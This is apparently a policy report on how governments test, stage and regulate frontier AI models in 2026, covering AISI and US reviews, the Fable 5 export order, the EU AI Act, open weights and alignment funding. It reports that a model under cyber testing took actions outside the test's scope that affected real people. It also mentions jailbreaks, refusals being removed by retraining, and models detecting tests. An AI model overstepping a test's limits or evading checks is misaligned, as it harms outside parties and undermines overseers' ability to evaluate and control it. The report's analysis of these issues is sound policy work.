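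In a 2026 test, Britain's AISI asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model's cyber safeguards were off and it had internet access, which was normal for AISI's cyber tests at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI published a report on 4 August and paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. It then tightened internet controls, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By 1 October it was able to resume most evaluations.

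The incident revealed something about the model's behaviour that a capability score would have missed. It also showed that testing a model without its safeguards is both more informative and more dangerous, so a developer has a legitimate reason to ask how secure a foreign laboratory is before sending it such a model.

### What the United States asks of developers

The US government asks developers for early access to their most capable models but does not formally require it. President Trump set out the request on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency uses classified hacking tests to decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask whether a model in development qualifies. If it does, they can give the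 government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom they and the government choose together. The order bars the use of these provisions to create a mandatory licence or permit.

*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, says that a draft from May allowed up to 90 days for the review and that some industry officials wanted 14. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the early access but called on Congress to make it mandatory.

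Officials finished the detailed framework by the August deadline and kept it secret. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not say who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called it a de facto licensing system. That description is hard to reconcile with the text of the order, but the government has other ways to pressure developers. Over the summer it banned exports of an earlier Mythos model after the Commerce Department raised concerns that users could bypass the model's safeguards, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). It later lifted the ban. A company that has faced such a ban, or seen a rival face one, may not feel free to turn down a voluntary review.

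On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed a separate accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the other signatories as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk. The companies promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor to check that they work, and a board committee to review the auditor's reports. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the companies also promised protections against unintended access to systems, and that Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

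Trump called the accord "morally binding", but in practice nobody can enforce it. The text leaves open turning the steps into law later. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already doing some of what they promised. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with room for innovation. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, doubted that self-policing deserved so much faith after the year's hacking incidents.

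The accord also differs from pre-release testing because an auditor can confirm that a company follows its own procedures without finding out what a new model can do. None of the published steps gives a government access to a model or mentions allies.

### Which allies may see an American model

Britain's trouble getting access to models began before the White House request became public. At the start of September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to certain US organisations and, for the first time, did not give the model to Britain's AISI first. Jones reports that AISI tested OpenAI's Astra that same week.

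On 24 September, Politico revealed that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from AISI until US reviewers had finished. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the request to three models the companies had launched two days earlier: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The official told Politico this was "because they're American companies", a remark quoted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), and added that the policy applied to every new frontier model. If so, US reviewers had presumably finished with Astra before the British began, but no public account confirms it.

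The security argument has some force, because a model that can find flaws in government software is dangerous if it leaks, and every extra laboratory that holds it adds some risk. But testing in strict sequence leaves the second tester much less time. Suppose a developer finishes a model 40 days before its planned release. If both countries start at once, each has 40 days, but if Britain waits for a 30-day American review, it has only ten. If the developer then brings the release forward by ten days, Britain has none. This also hurts Americans, because British testers would have less time to find flaws in safeguards that protect people in the United States too.

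The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report that the administration had dropped the request by 11 October. American developers could again give Britain early access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. Counting from the release of Mythos 5.1, Britain's access was in doubt for more than five weeks.

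It is less clear what CAISI may share with allies. CAISI exchanges evaluation methods with the other members of the Network, and the 2024 memorandum provides for sharing information about models. But the executive order makes early access subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure rules, and Conner lists sharing with foreign governments among the questions the unpublished framework leaves open. A British tester may therefore know how CAISI runs a hacking test but not how the latest model scored.

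The institutes still describe each other as partners. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which AISI published the day after the Telegraph report, refers to AISI's work with the "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence". This appears to be a new name for CAISI, in line with Trump's instruction that agencies call AI "super intelligence".

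### Other pairs

Britain and Canada have been partners almost as long but have achieved less in testing. They announced their partnership on the science of AI safety in May 2024 and renewed it on 13 October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) promises regular exchanges on frontier models and evaluation methods, work on compatible security standards, and the use of Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports. The Five Eyes are an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. The two governments are still only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

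The Five Eyes provision may prove the most useful part, though it offers nothing to Japan, Singapore or the European Union. Secrecy is a main obstacle to sharing test results, and the Five Eyes governments already have a trusted way to exchange secrets.

American cooperation with Singapore and Japan has produced documents rather than model tests. In October 2023, Singapore and the United States published a "crosswalk", a table matching the items in Singapore's AI testing framework to those in NIST's guidance on managing AI risk. Japan and the United States did the same for Japanese guidance in 2024. A company that follows one country's guidance can use these tables to see how much of the other country's guidance it already meets. This saves paperwork and could help with mutual recognition later, but it gives the governments no new information about any particular model.

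The British–American pair stands out because AISI built up a large technical staff early and the leading developers were willing to give it access. Other pairs can easily copy the memorandum, but they would find the staff and the access much harder to reproduce.

### The limits of testing by consent

AISI cannot compel a company to hand over a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that changing this would take legislation. A company can therefore cooperate for years and then withhold the model that worries people most. AISI says it wants to help the industry develop good practice, which could later inform formal standards, and does not want to impose requirements on developers. A sensible argument for this approach is that a willing developer can offer engineers' time and versions without safeguards, while a reluctant one might do only what the law requires. A legal duty would at least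 stop access from depending on the continued willingness of companies or the US government, and it needn't prevent companies from offering more.

A legal duty in Britain could apply to companies that want to sell a model there, but Mythos 5.1 went only to American organisations. Parliament could hardly force a company to submit a model it wasn't offering in Britain, particularly if the US government had banned its export.

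Time is another constraint. A month is long enough for automated tests, which can run in days, but rarely for a study of whether a model helps novices with laboratory work. It may also be too short to find an unusual attack. CAISI's agreements with developers also cover testing after release, which is when it found the ChatGPT Agent flaws. But a fix after release comes too late for an open-weight model, since users can keep the flawed copy. Models can also increasingly detect when they are being tested, which makes a good result less reassuring.

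Secrecy makes this testing hard for outsiders to judge. The institutes have good reasons to withhold hacking tasks and biology questions, but those reasons don't apply to basic facts such as how long a test lasted, whether the safeguards were off, and whether the developer fixed what the testers found. The two 2024 reports gave more detail about results than CAISI's May 2026 statement gives about any of its 40 evaluations.

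Countries without a major developer or a strong institute depend on what other countries publish. Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, said an earlier Mythos model was serious enough to warrant the attention of all finance ministers, yet Canada is still exploring coordinated tests with its closest partner in this field. Kenya belongs to the Network but has no comparable access to unreleased models.

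The companies and governments have answered only some of these complaints. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to Mythos 5.1 to more domestic and international partners "as quickly as possible". The Cabinet Office responded that AISI continued to work closely with industry, including Anthropic. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI prepare for less privileged access by helping British testing firms grow and by researching ways to verify what AI developers and agents do. That would make the institute less vulnerable to another request like September's, though outside expertise cannot replace access to a model before its public release.

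## How would a staged release work across borders?

As of early December 2026, there is no procedure for staging a release under conditions that several governments accept. Developers choose the stages themselves, and government involvement varies. The European Union has binding safety duties but no approval step, while Britain relies on voluntary testing. In June 2026, the United States issued an export order that led Anthropic to switch off two models for all customers worldwide.

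The practice began with GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it for spam and fake news, so it first published only a small version, with about 124 million parameters. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI staged the release by model size, whereas today's staged releases go by who can use the model. It also published the weights each time, so no stage could be undone. A company that holds back alone can delay access only until someone else builds a similar model. Two researchers from Brown University released their own copy of the full-sized GPT-2 three months before OpenAI did.

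### The stages

A model today can pass through six stages, though developers may skip some or change the order. The middle column lists evidence that a government could reasonably demand before each stage, but few governments demand any of it now.

| Stage | Evidence to demand first | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Planned computing power, forecasts of ability, protection against theft | Yes, by stopping the run or deleting the model |
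| Internal use | Tests for sabotage and uninvited hacking, limits on what agents may do, logs | Partly; code the model has written stays in use |
| Government testers | Proof that the testing laboratory is secure | Yes, unless the model leaks or acts outside the test |
| Selected organisations | Capability results, checks on each user's identity, purpose and security | Access yes; knowledge of flaws already found, no |
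| General access with safeguards | Attempts to break the safeguards, monitoring, a withdrawal plan | Yes, within hours, at a high cost to users |
| Open weights | Tests after hostile retraining, with every safeguard removed | No |

Release steps that are harder to reverse need stronger evidence. A company that gives a model to fifty banks can tolerate some doubt about its tests, because it can correct a mistake by closing their accounts. It can't withdraw a model that thousands of strangers have downloaded to their own computers.

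A model that writes its developer's software could introduce a flaw that remains after the company switches the model off, and the company may then use that software to train its next model. The risks of such internal use are easy to underrate because no customer is involved.

### Mythos Preview goes to a chosen few

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with an exceptional ability to find and exploit software flaws, and withheld it from the public. Its Project Glasswing programme gave access to companies that would use the model to repair their own software. The Decoder counted 12 American technology companies in the core group, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

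The plan was to let defenders find flaws before attackers had a similar tool. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Checking and repairing the flaws had become slower than finding them.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet security requirements before it got access. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. The company did not list the countries, but the Financial Times named 14: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats this list. None of the 14 is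 in Africa or Latin America. A test based on the number of people affected also favours large suppliers over a small country's power grid, although the small country gains if its supplier fixes the software.

### Fable 5 and the June export order

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. This makes staging much more flexible than it was with GPT-2, because the company can move a user to a different stage by changing the filters between the user and the model. The main filters are classifiers, which Anthropic set to block many harmless requests as well as dangerous ones, so that a request just outside what they block would still be far from dangerous.

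The US government, Britain's AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. None found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). On 12 June, three days after release, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

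The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same code. Anthropic stood to gain the most from lifting the order, but outsiders with the Amazon report could check these findings. If the findings are right, the order removed a model for capabilities that attackers could already get elsewhere.

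On 26 June, in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some users, all of them American organisations. The department lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the model returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but interrupted ordinary programming work more often. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that it was still unclear what had satisfied the department's concern about foreign users.

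The shutdown was also incomplete, since some early partners kept access to Mythos Preview throughout, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, which cites Bloomberg.

European politicians saw the order as a warning about dependence. French politician Gabriel Attal said that "the AI wars have started", and European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that measures should not discriminate against partners. A commentary from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, objected to filtering users by nationality. Under such a rule, an American criminal could keep access while a French engineer protecting a power station would lose it. Governments can more easily enforce their laws against people at home, but that is a reason to check who users are and where they work, which Glasswing already did.

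Part of the trouble was that nobody had agreed how severe a jailbreak must be before a government acts. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first measure. A shared scale would also let one government tell another that a finding was severe without revealing the prompt.

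### Who got Mythos abroad, and who waited

In April, Britain was testing Mythos Preview while European Union authorities had almost no visibility into it. IAPP reported that Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Regnier responded that the Commission would make sure it got access "if needed" once its enforcement powers began in August.

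Anthropic proposed access for ENISA in late May, and the two sides then spent months negotiating the terms, during which the export order intervened. Agence Europe quoted a source close to the talks who said the European side first had to guarantee secure access. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, three months after selected partners had received it. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* adds that ENISA may use the model only for defence and that NATO is also in Glasswing.

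| Who | Received | Refused or delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's AISI | Mythos Preview by April; Fable 5's safeguards before launch | Mythos 5.1 at its September launch |
| ENISA | Mythos 5 in September | Mythos Preview in April and May; Mythos 5.1 |
| Glasswing organisations outside the US | Places in the programme from June | Mythos 5 during the export order, and for a time after it |

In November, Anthropic moved closer to an open application process. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable 5.2 is available to everyone, while organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through two verification programmes. This is fairer than a private list, because organisations that Anthropic has never heard of can apply. But Anthropic still decides who gets access, and its announcement gives foreign governments no role in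 the decision. On 30 November, it opened Mythos 5.2 to verified American public-sector security teams on a government cloud service, according to *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).

*Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reported that in May, while the Commission was still asking Anthropic for Mythos, OpenAI was sharing a cyber version of GPT-5.5 with the Commission's AI Office, businesses and governments. By September, ENISA also had GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's latest model (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*). In June, however, OpenAI had at first given GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers.

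OpenAI's approach was faster for allies, but not necessarily better overall. A company with a more dangerous model has more reason to insist on a secure laboratory, and the public record doesn't show how the models compared when each company made its decision. In both programmes, European officials depended on a company's goodwill. The Commission and ENISA are now drawing up a plan for structured access to advanced models, including a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026. If the plan works, it would at least remove security as a reason for months of negotiation.

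### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act is the main binding multinational law on frontier models. It applies in all 27 member states to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

The Act imposes its strictest duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Engineers estimate that number as six times the model's parameters times the number of tokens, or pieces of text, it trained on. If an American company trained a hypothetical model, Heron, with 400 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, the total would be 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³), or 4.8 × 10²⁵, nearly five times the threshold. The company would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of knowing that it will, which may be well before training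 ends.

The company must then evaluate Heron, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also reduce any systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Act contains few details on how to do this; they are in the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that companies can follow to show that they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed the whole Code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

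A signatory examines at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It decides in advance how much risk it will accept, much as companies promised to do at the Seoul summit, and commits not to proceed if a model's risk exceeds that level. It must normally bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe or it can't find anyone qualified. It also sends the AI Office a report on the model by the launch date, though the full report can follow up to 15 working days later if the company sends an interim one on time.

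A company doesn't need the Commission's permission to release a model, and can launch it the same day it sends its report. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require safeguards, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers mostly take effect after release, because an investigation takes much longer than a launch. But they can delay a launch indirectly, since a company that expects the Commission to order a withdrawal has good reason to settle the matter first, or to launch later in Europe than elsewhere.

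The Commission's powers also fit the Mythos dispute less well than Regnier's remark suggested. The Commission can demand access to check whether a developer is complying with the Act, which is different from letting ENISA use the model to look for flaws in European networks, as a cybersecurity agency would want to do. In April, Anthropic could also have argued that a model it supplied to American companies wasn't on the EU market. That argument became much weaker in June, when organisations in several member states joined Glasswing.

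Internal use is the most uncertain part. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Its preamble says the duties for models don't apply to purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product and don't affect people's rights, but it also says models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The Commission's 2025 guidelines take the broader view, treating a model's life cycle as starting with its main training run. A company that used Heron for a year to design its successor, without selling it, could still plausibly argue that the Act didn't apply.

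Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) goes further by proposing government limits on autonomous AI research that tighten as models become more capable and need less human direction. These limits would apply directly to companies' internal use of models, but governments would need some way to find out about that use.

### One model, three jurisdictions

Suppose Heron's developer uses the model internally in January, gives it to government testers in February and selected companies in March, launches it in April and publishes its weights in October. The table shows how the rules of late 2026 would apply at each stage.

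| Stage | EU | UK | US | Duplicate or gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Notice to the Commission | No duty | No federal duty | Gap: Britain may not know that Heron exists |
| Internal use | Duties disputed | No duty | No federal duty; a California law of 2025 calls for summaries of catastrophic risk | Gap: no government has to test Heron first |
| Government testers | No test required before launch | Voluntary tests by AISI | Voluntary tests, with up to 30 days' early access | Duplicate: hacking, biology and safeguards |
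| Selected companies | Duties apply once EU customers have it | Developer vets users | Developer and government choose "trusted partners" | Duplicate: one bank may face several security checks |
| General access | Report due; Commission may act later | No approval | No approval; an export order is possible | Duplicate: outside evaluators repeat tests. Gap: smaller languages |
| Open weights | Duties apply, but a withdrawal can't reach copies | No approval | No approval | Gap: nobody has to agree to an irreversible step |

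Most of the duplicated testing measures Heron's abilities shortly before launch. The developer, CAISI, AISI and an outside evaluator hired to satisfy the Code might all check its hacking skills. Some repetition is useful, since the first joint tests gave conflicting results for the same models. But it occupies the few specialists who could otherwise be examining internal use or hostile retraining, which no government is required to test.

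On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the Commission, called for mandatory tests before release and for outside experts to have enough access to judge the risks. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore among the signatories, but not the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India. The United States and Britain have the most experience of testing unreleased models. If each signatory wrote its own test, the duplication shown in the table would get much worse.

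### Mutual recognition

Mutual recognition would remove some of this duplication, for example by letting the EU rely on AISI's test of Heron. Microsoft's proposal supports mutual recognition where requirements and methods are equivalent. Microsoft sells in nearly every country and would save a great deal, but the case for it doesn't depend on the company's motives.

Chemical safety testing offers a good model. Since 1981, members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have accepted each other's safety data on chemicals if the laboratory followed agreed test methods and passed inspections. Each country still makes its own decision, so one can ban a pesticide and another allow it after reading the same study. Under a similar arrangement for AI, the EU could accept the result of a British test of an AI system's hacking ability and still decide for itself whether the result called for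 stronger safeguards. Governments could then share tests before agreeing on how much risk to tolerate.

Countries could save a lot of work by dividing the tests among themselves. Suppose hacking, biology and safeguard tests each take ten staff-weeks. If evaluators from the United States, Britain and the EU each run all three, the total is 90 staff-weeks. If each leads one subject and the other two repeat a random fifth of it, each subject takes 14 staff-weeks (10 + 2 + 2) and the total is 42.

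Repeating a fifth of the tasks is meant to catch mistakes. In a test of 200 tasks, the other evaluators would rerun 40. If the leading institute had mishandled 20 tasks, they would have about a 99% chance of rerunning at least one of them, but if it had mishandled only two, the chance would be 36%. Spot checks can expose careless work, but they could easily miss a single wrongly graded task in which the model did something alarming. It makes sense to keep a second full test for the most serious dangers.

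Recognition would also need:

- a common method, including for elicitation, to avoid the differences in set-up that skewed the Network's pilot;
- inspection of the testing bodies, with a way to suspend one that does poor work;
- proof that each country is discussing the same model and the same safeguards;
- permission to share enough of the logs for another government to check the result.

The third condition is hard to meet because AI systems can change after testing, whereas a pesticide keeps the same formula from year to year. When Fable 5 went back on sale on 1 July, it had a different classifier from the one testers had attacked before 9 June. A certificate for the earlier version would have been little evidence of how well the new classifier blocked attacks. Governments could agree on which changes cancel a result, but they would have to do so before a developer was eager to release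 an updated version.

If one country's certificate opened every market, recognition would also give developers a reason to choose the country with the most lenient testers. The OECD approach reduces this danger because each government makes its own decision, but weak data would still mislead all of them. Recognition faces a political obstacle too. In September the White House wanted to finish its own reviews before British testers saw a model, so it was far from accepting British results in place of American ones.

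### Open weights

Every safeguard in the Fable release depends on Anthropic running the model on computers it controls. The classifiers are separate from the model, so anyone with a copy of the weights could leave them out. Refusals trained into the model are more durable, but a skilled user can undo much of that training with a modest amount of further training. The developer also can't monitor how people use their copies.

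A sensible test for an open-weight release therefore starts from the assumption that the safeguards will fail. In 2025, before publishing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI trained a version to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, and judged that it fell short of the company's threshold for high risk. This result is much better evidence than a list of requests the model refused. But it depends on how well OpenAI trained that version, and someone may find a better training method a year later, when the published weights can't be withdrawn.

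The best argument for open weights became stronger in June, when a hospital in Lyon that relied on Fable 5 lost it overnight because of a foreign government's order. A hospital running an open-weight model on its own computers would have been unaffected. For countries without a frontier developer, open weights may be the only access that nobody else can cut off. They also let researchers study a model's inner workings without asking its maker, and let people adapt it to languages that large companies neglect.

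Supporters add that governments should judge a release by the danger it adds to what is already available. That is fair for a model that matches existing ones. But if governments applied this test to every model, each release would raise the baseline for the next, and a series of small steps could reach a very dangerous level without any single step looking unacceptable. A fixed capability threshold for publishing weights would avoid this and still allow most models to be open.

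Developers could also filter dangerous material out of the training data, so the model never learns it. This is more promising for biology, where the most dangerous knowledge is fairly specialised, than for hacking, which overlaps heavily with ordinary programming.

Open-weight models limit what staged release can achieve, even for companies that never publish their weights. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the newer gap held for Mythos Preview, a comparable model would be free to download some time between August and November 2026, leaving defenders until then to prepare. In June, Anthropic estimated that many other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. It also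 thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations would need advanced cyber tools, but Glasswing had only about 200 two months after the launch.

Governments could try to lengthen that period by asking developers to offer a powerful model as a hosted service for, say, six months before publishing its weights. Testers would see how people misused it, and software companies could fix the flaws the model found. But researchers, and countries that want a model nobody can switch off, would always be half a year behind. If only Western governments agreed to a delay, it would achieve little, since Chinese companies make both of the open-weight models in AISI's comparison.

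## What do countries do together on alignment research?

Countries cooperate on alignment research mainly by funding it, helping researchers agree on what to study, and supporting a shared summary of the evidence. Britain runs a joint fund, with contributions from Canada, Australia and several companies. Singapore hosts meetings on research priorities, and 29 countries, including China, have nominated advisers to the summary. The US government isn't listed as a partner or contributor for 2026 in any of these efforts, although American companies and universities take part in all of them.

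### The Alignment Project

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 to fund alignment research in many disciplines. Its foreign government partners are the AI safety institutes of Canada and Australia. Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services also contribute, as do charities, investors and British research agencies. The UK government invited partners to offer grants, computing time or venture capital. UK AISI's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) put the initial sum at more than £15 million. In February 2026, new partners brought the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

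The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals. Sixty won grants, or about one applicant in 13. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the winners work in eight countries. Their fields include mathematics, economics and cognitive science. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000.

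Because AISI runs the selection, the project is closer to a British fund with foreign contributors than to a programme that governments manage together. This spares the partners a long negotiation over whose researchers get funded, but it leaves the fund dependent on one institute's plans. In February the British government promised a second round for the summer. UK AISI now says on the fund's home page, *The Alignment Project*, that applications are closed and a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though it expects to offer other academic grants. The page reports no findings from the first 60 projects, which received their awards only recently.

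The fund is worth about $36 million by GovConExec's conversion. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, estimate that developing a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so the whole fund would cover less than a fifth of the cost of one. They also note that companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars in infrastructure, and the fund equals about 0.04% of every $100 billion. The comparison is rough because most of the infrastructure serves customers, and companies don't publish comparable figures for their own alignment research. An average grant can pay a small team of mathematicians for a few years, but it buys very little time on the machines that train frontier models.

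### Two of the funded projects

One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for a system called Scientist AI. Most language models learn from text whose authors argue, boast and sometimes lie, and the models can pick up those habits. LawZero wants its system to track where each statement came from and how far to trust it. If a builder writes that a bridge is safe, the system should learn this as the builder's claim rather than as a fact.

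Scientist AI also has one component that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible. It should assess claims without pursuing goals of its own, because a system with no goals has less reason to deceive anyone. Customers might prefer an agent that does their work for them, but Scientist AI might not have to replace agents if it could screen their actions and block the dangerous ones.

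Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying the more basic question of whether researchers can predict what kind of model a training run will produce. Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its errors. People often picture this as a ball rolling across a landscape in which height represents error. Many valleys may be equally low, so the models in them do equally well on the training tasks but may behave differently elsewhere. One model might have learned to answer honestly and another to please whoever marks the answers.

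The usual training methods work like a ball that loses energy as it rolls and settles in a valley that is hard to predict. Silverstein and Ganguli's method, Energy Conserving Descent, works more like a ball without friction, which keeps moving and visits places according to a known probability distribution. Researchers could then calculate how likely training is to end in one kind of region and perhaps change the odds. Silverstein and Ganguli will test the method at a meaningful scale and examine whether it can steer training away from simple, misaligned solutions. Even if the mathematics works, they will still need a way to recognise which regions contain aligned models.

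### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore has twice brought researchers together to agree on priorities. The first meeting, on 26 April 2025, drew more than 100 people from 11 countries and led to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025). The contributors included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the EU's AI Office, and the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes. All took part as individuals, so the document does not bind any company or government.

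A planning committee of eight, with members from Tsinghua and the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the first draft. It drew on existing lists of priorities, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic, AISI and NIST. All the participants could then comment, and the writers revised the text over several rounds to capture points of broad agreement. This method is good for finding topics that nobody objects to, but less useful for deciding which of them to fund next.

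Song and colleagues divide the research into three areas:

- Risk assessment covers how severe and how likely a harm is, and includes tests of dangerous abilities, forecasting, and secure facilities for outside auditors.
- Development covers specifying how a system should behave, designing it to do so, and verifying that it does. Most alignment research belongs here.
- Control covers monitoring a system once it is in use and stepping in when something goes wrong.

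For an AI agent that manages a bank's records, assessment would involve checking whether it might delete records to finish a task sooner. Development would involve specifying what the agent may do and training it to comply, and control might involve adding a second program that watches for deletions and stops them.

The writers picked out topics that rivals could work on together by asking whether developers would find it in their own interest to share the results widely. They compare this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but cooperate on aviation safety, where sharing gives little competitive edge. Their examples include risk thresholds, risk-management standards and some ways to check developers' claims. They flag such topics as they arise and do not score every item, so the document doesn't show how close the other topics came to qualifying. The comparison is also weaker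 for the United States and China, which are military as well as commercial rivals.

A second meeting, on 18 and 19 May 2026, produced an update, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). This time participants came from 13 countries, and staff from Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and Ant Group joined those from the American companies. The update adds a fourth area, societal resilience, because growing misuse and malfunctions have shown that prevention isn't enough. Resilience includes patching software faster and screening orders for synthetic DNA. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

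The update is more specific than its predecessor about which alignment research is urgent. Developers increasingly use AI to supervise other AI, including in safety tests, so researchers need ways to check the supervising AI. They also need tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, and models whose written reasoning stays honest and readable. But Bengio and colleagues also say that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. If so, more research would help only partly, because developers also need stronger reasons to use those methods.

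### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report began with the Bletchley summit in 2023, where governments asked for a shared assessment of the science. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Bengio chairs the report, and AISI and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, provide the secretariat.

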